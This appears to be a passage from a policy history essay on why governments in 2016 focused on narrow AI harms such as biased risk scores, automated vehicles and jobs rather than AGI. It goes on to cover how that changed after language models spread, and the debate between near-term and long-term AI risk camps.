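In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published evidence that a commercial program gave racially biased risk scores to criminal defendants. Some American judges were using those scores in sentencing and bail decisions. Speakers at the White House workshops often cited the case. The council described a similar danger in hiring, where a program trained on biased past decisions may repeat that bias even if its developers are not biased.

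Automated cars and drones needed officials' attention for other reasons. Tens of thousands of people died on American roads each year, and experts expected automated vehicles to eventually prevent most of those deaths. The Federal Aviation Administration expected more than 600,000 commercial drones to be registered by August 2017. Officials had to decide within months what these machines would be allowed to do.

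Voters cared more about jobs than about General AI. President Obama told *Wired* that most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity (Robohub, *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, 2016). The White House published a separate report on automation and jobs in December 2016, but it never published one on General AI.

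Urgent problems tend to displace remote ones, but here they also led officials to write about AGI. The White House, the Commons committee and the European Parliament all took up AI because of its practical effects, and each then wrote something about machines as intelligent as people. Without the cars and the risk scores, those reports might not have been written. One official could also have produced a fuller study of AGI in a year without delaying the drone rule.

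### A subject that researchers avoided

Many specialists found talk of AGI unhelpful or embarrassing. Müller and Bostrom wrote that only a small minority of researchers, who usually adopted the label "AGI", pursued general AI directly. For most of the field, general AI was a long-term guiding idea. An official who asked a typical computer science professor for advice in 2015 would probably have heard about image recognition and data rather than AGI.

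Stanford's panel had the same preference. Its members contrasted their findings with the "more fantastic predictions" in the popular press. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who chaired the study's committee, wanted to place AI in the settings where it affects people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the real world*. In July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was an existential risk and that regulation should begin. The philosopher Don Howard opened his reply by saying that Musk was wrong.

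Companies had commercial reasons to agree, since a company that hoped to avoid regulation had little to gain from telling officials that its research might one day threaten humanity. Calo wrote that the few firms that dominated AI would prefer ethical standards to binding rules, because they could change or ignore a standard without penalty. In 2016 Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI to set good practice.

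However, some of the most prominent laboratories did discuss artificial general intelligence. DeepMind described its mission as solving intelligence, and OpenAI's founders wrote about the benefits and dangers of human-level AI when they announced the organisation in December 2015. The concern also had a long history in the field. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

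There is no record of an official leaving AGI out of a document for fear of ridicule, so this explanation depends on what researchers thought and on the assumption that officials followed them. The assumption is plausible for the White House, whose report linked the fear of superintelligence to science fiction.

### What changed when language models spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year governments were treating general AI systems as a separate subject. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park on the most capable models and announced an AI Safety Institute to test them. In 2024 the European Union adopted its rules on general-purpose AI models, and that November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Congress later named AGI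 in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

Expert forecasts moved at about the same time as governments did, though they should have moved first if AGI's distance had been the main obstacle. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' summer 2022 survey still put a 50% chance at around 2060, and a repeat in late 2023 moved it to 2047. Language models probably changed the minds of experts and politicians together. The 2026 forecasts are harder to reconcile with distance as the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still expects AGI more than twenty years from now, which "at least decades" fairly summarizes. The council used this estimate in 2016 to justify giving AGI little attention, yet President Trump signed an accord on superintelligence with technology executives in September 2026. The number of respected people who think AGI could arrive much sooner has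 changed more than the median forecast, and a government may reasonably respond to them without adopting their forecast.

The institutional explanation predicts the timing better. As long as AI was used in cars or loan decisions, the regulators for cars or loans could deal with it. A language model that writes software, gives medical advice and drafts contracts belongs to no single sector. The European Union's AI Act fits this explanation closely. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI by its use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states began to add such rules during the negotiations, and these became one of the main disputes after ChatGPT appeared. But a product that crosses sectors needs only rules on general-purpose software, so the institutional explanation does not show why politicians also began to discuss machines that might surpass people.

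The warnings of January 2015 came from famous people and many AI researchers, but no general system was on sale, and the warnings led to a few passages in broad reports. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, joined the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By then millions of people had tried such a product, and new institutions followed. Two episodes can't prove much, but they suggest that neither the warnings nor the product alone would have led to those institutions.

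Legislators later found a measurable substitute for AGI, though the concept itself remained as disputed as before. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a number that a company can calculate before anyone decides whether the model is intelligent. Binding rules followed once legislators had this substitute, which supports the view that they had not written such rules earlier because they had nothing definite to regulate.

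The weakest explanation is that officials ignored AGI because bias, jobs and road safety kept them busy. If so, they should have waited until those problems eased, but governments took up AGI in 2023, when AI was causing more disputes over jobs, copyright and false information than in 2016. Urgency does seem to guide official attention, but the new models made general AI feel urgent too.

### Was the focus on narrow AI a mistake?

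Calo thought governments had the right priorities and feared that they might abandon them. He called the belief that AI threatens human existence "oddly tenacious", though he conceded that, if true, it would seem to dwarf every other policy concern. His case therefore depends on the threat being improbable. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Sorry Elon Musk machines will not win*, he argued that nothing in the current literature suggested that AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal, let alone a human.

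In a later essay for the magazine *Undark*, Calo and a co-author put more emphasis on the harm this fear does. They wrote that prioritizing a speculative risk of annihilation distracts from protecting vulnerable people and sharing the benefits of AI fairly. They added that it raises the status of the people closest to the technology and suggests easier rules, which those people would love to follow. For example, a company expected to prevent a future catastrophe may avoid questions about how it treats job applicants today.

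The argument about improbability looks weaker in hindsight. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in June 2017, six months before Calo's article came out. A survey of existing methods can miss a new one, as the earlier success of neural networks had shown. Calo's point about distraction does not depend on any forecast, but it holds only if attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. The official documents of 2016 offer little support for that. The White House report had the fullest passage on General AI among them and also discussed biased algorithms at length.

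Bostrom made the opposite case with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first circulated in draft in 2016. They asked how good policy would change if superintelligence were a serious prospect. Because they assumed that governments would start from very different political positions, they described directions in which to move, such as more safety research, stronger protection against a race between developers, a wide distribution of the gains, and care for digital minds that might be able to suffer. They also wanted governments to be able to understand the technology and act on it quickly.

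Several policies for advanced AI take a long time to put in place, which is a reason to start early. Companies and countries are most likely to promise to share the profits of superintelligence while nobody knows who will earn them, because each then has some reason to want insurance against losing. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence* policy paper from Cambridge also assumed that AGI was a long way off, and recommended modest first steps, including regular meetings between policymakers, academics and industry, plans for different future scenarios, and prediction markets to improve forecasts.

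Early policy could also have targeted the wrong technology. In 2016 nobody knew that the first widely useful general systems would be language models trained on text from the internet. A detailed law might have regulated robots or programs that rewrite themselves, and its definitions could have been hard to remove later. This is a good objection to an early statute, but a much weaker one to a study, a small staff or a plan that officials could revise.

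Other writers thought the two sides had exaggerated their differences. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, argued in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018) that both sides, whichever effects worried them most, should want AI developers to care about how their work affects society. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described the divide as a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They expected the rules and institutions built by governments for existing systems to shape how governments handled more powerful ones.

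Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) and questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They separated four issues that people tend to conflate: how capable the systems are, when their effects will occur and how long they will last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Mass surveillance, for example, uses existing technology but could damage a society for generations, so someone can work on present systems because of long-term concerns.

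In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a political solution based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their deeper dispute. Their proposal resembles the White House's claim that the same policies serve either way, and it has the same limit, since the two sides would still disagree over the pace of research.

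Both sides already supported building technical expertise in government. The Stanford panel made it one of its main recommendations, Calo wanted it in every branch and level of government, and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn said a government would need it to handle superintelligence. The White House also recommended hiring senior specialists. Yet Britain had no public body for testing the most capable models until 2023, and had to recruit its staff after the models were already on sale. A focus on narrow AI did not require that delay, since the same specialists could have tested risk scores and driverless cars in the meantime.
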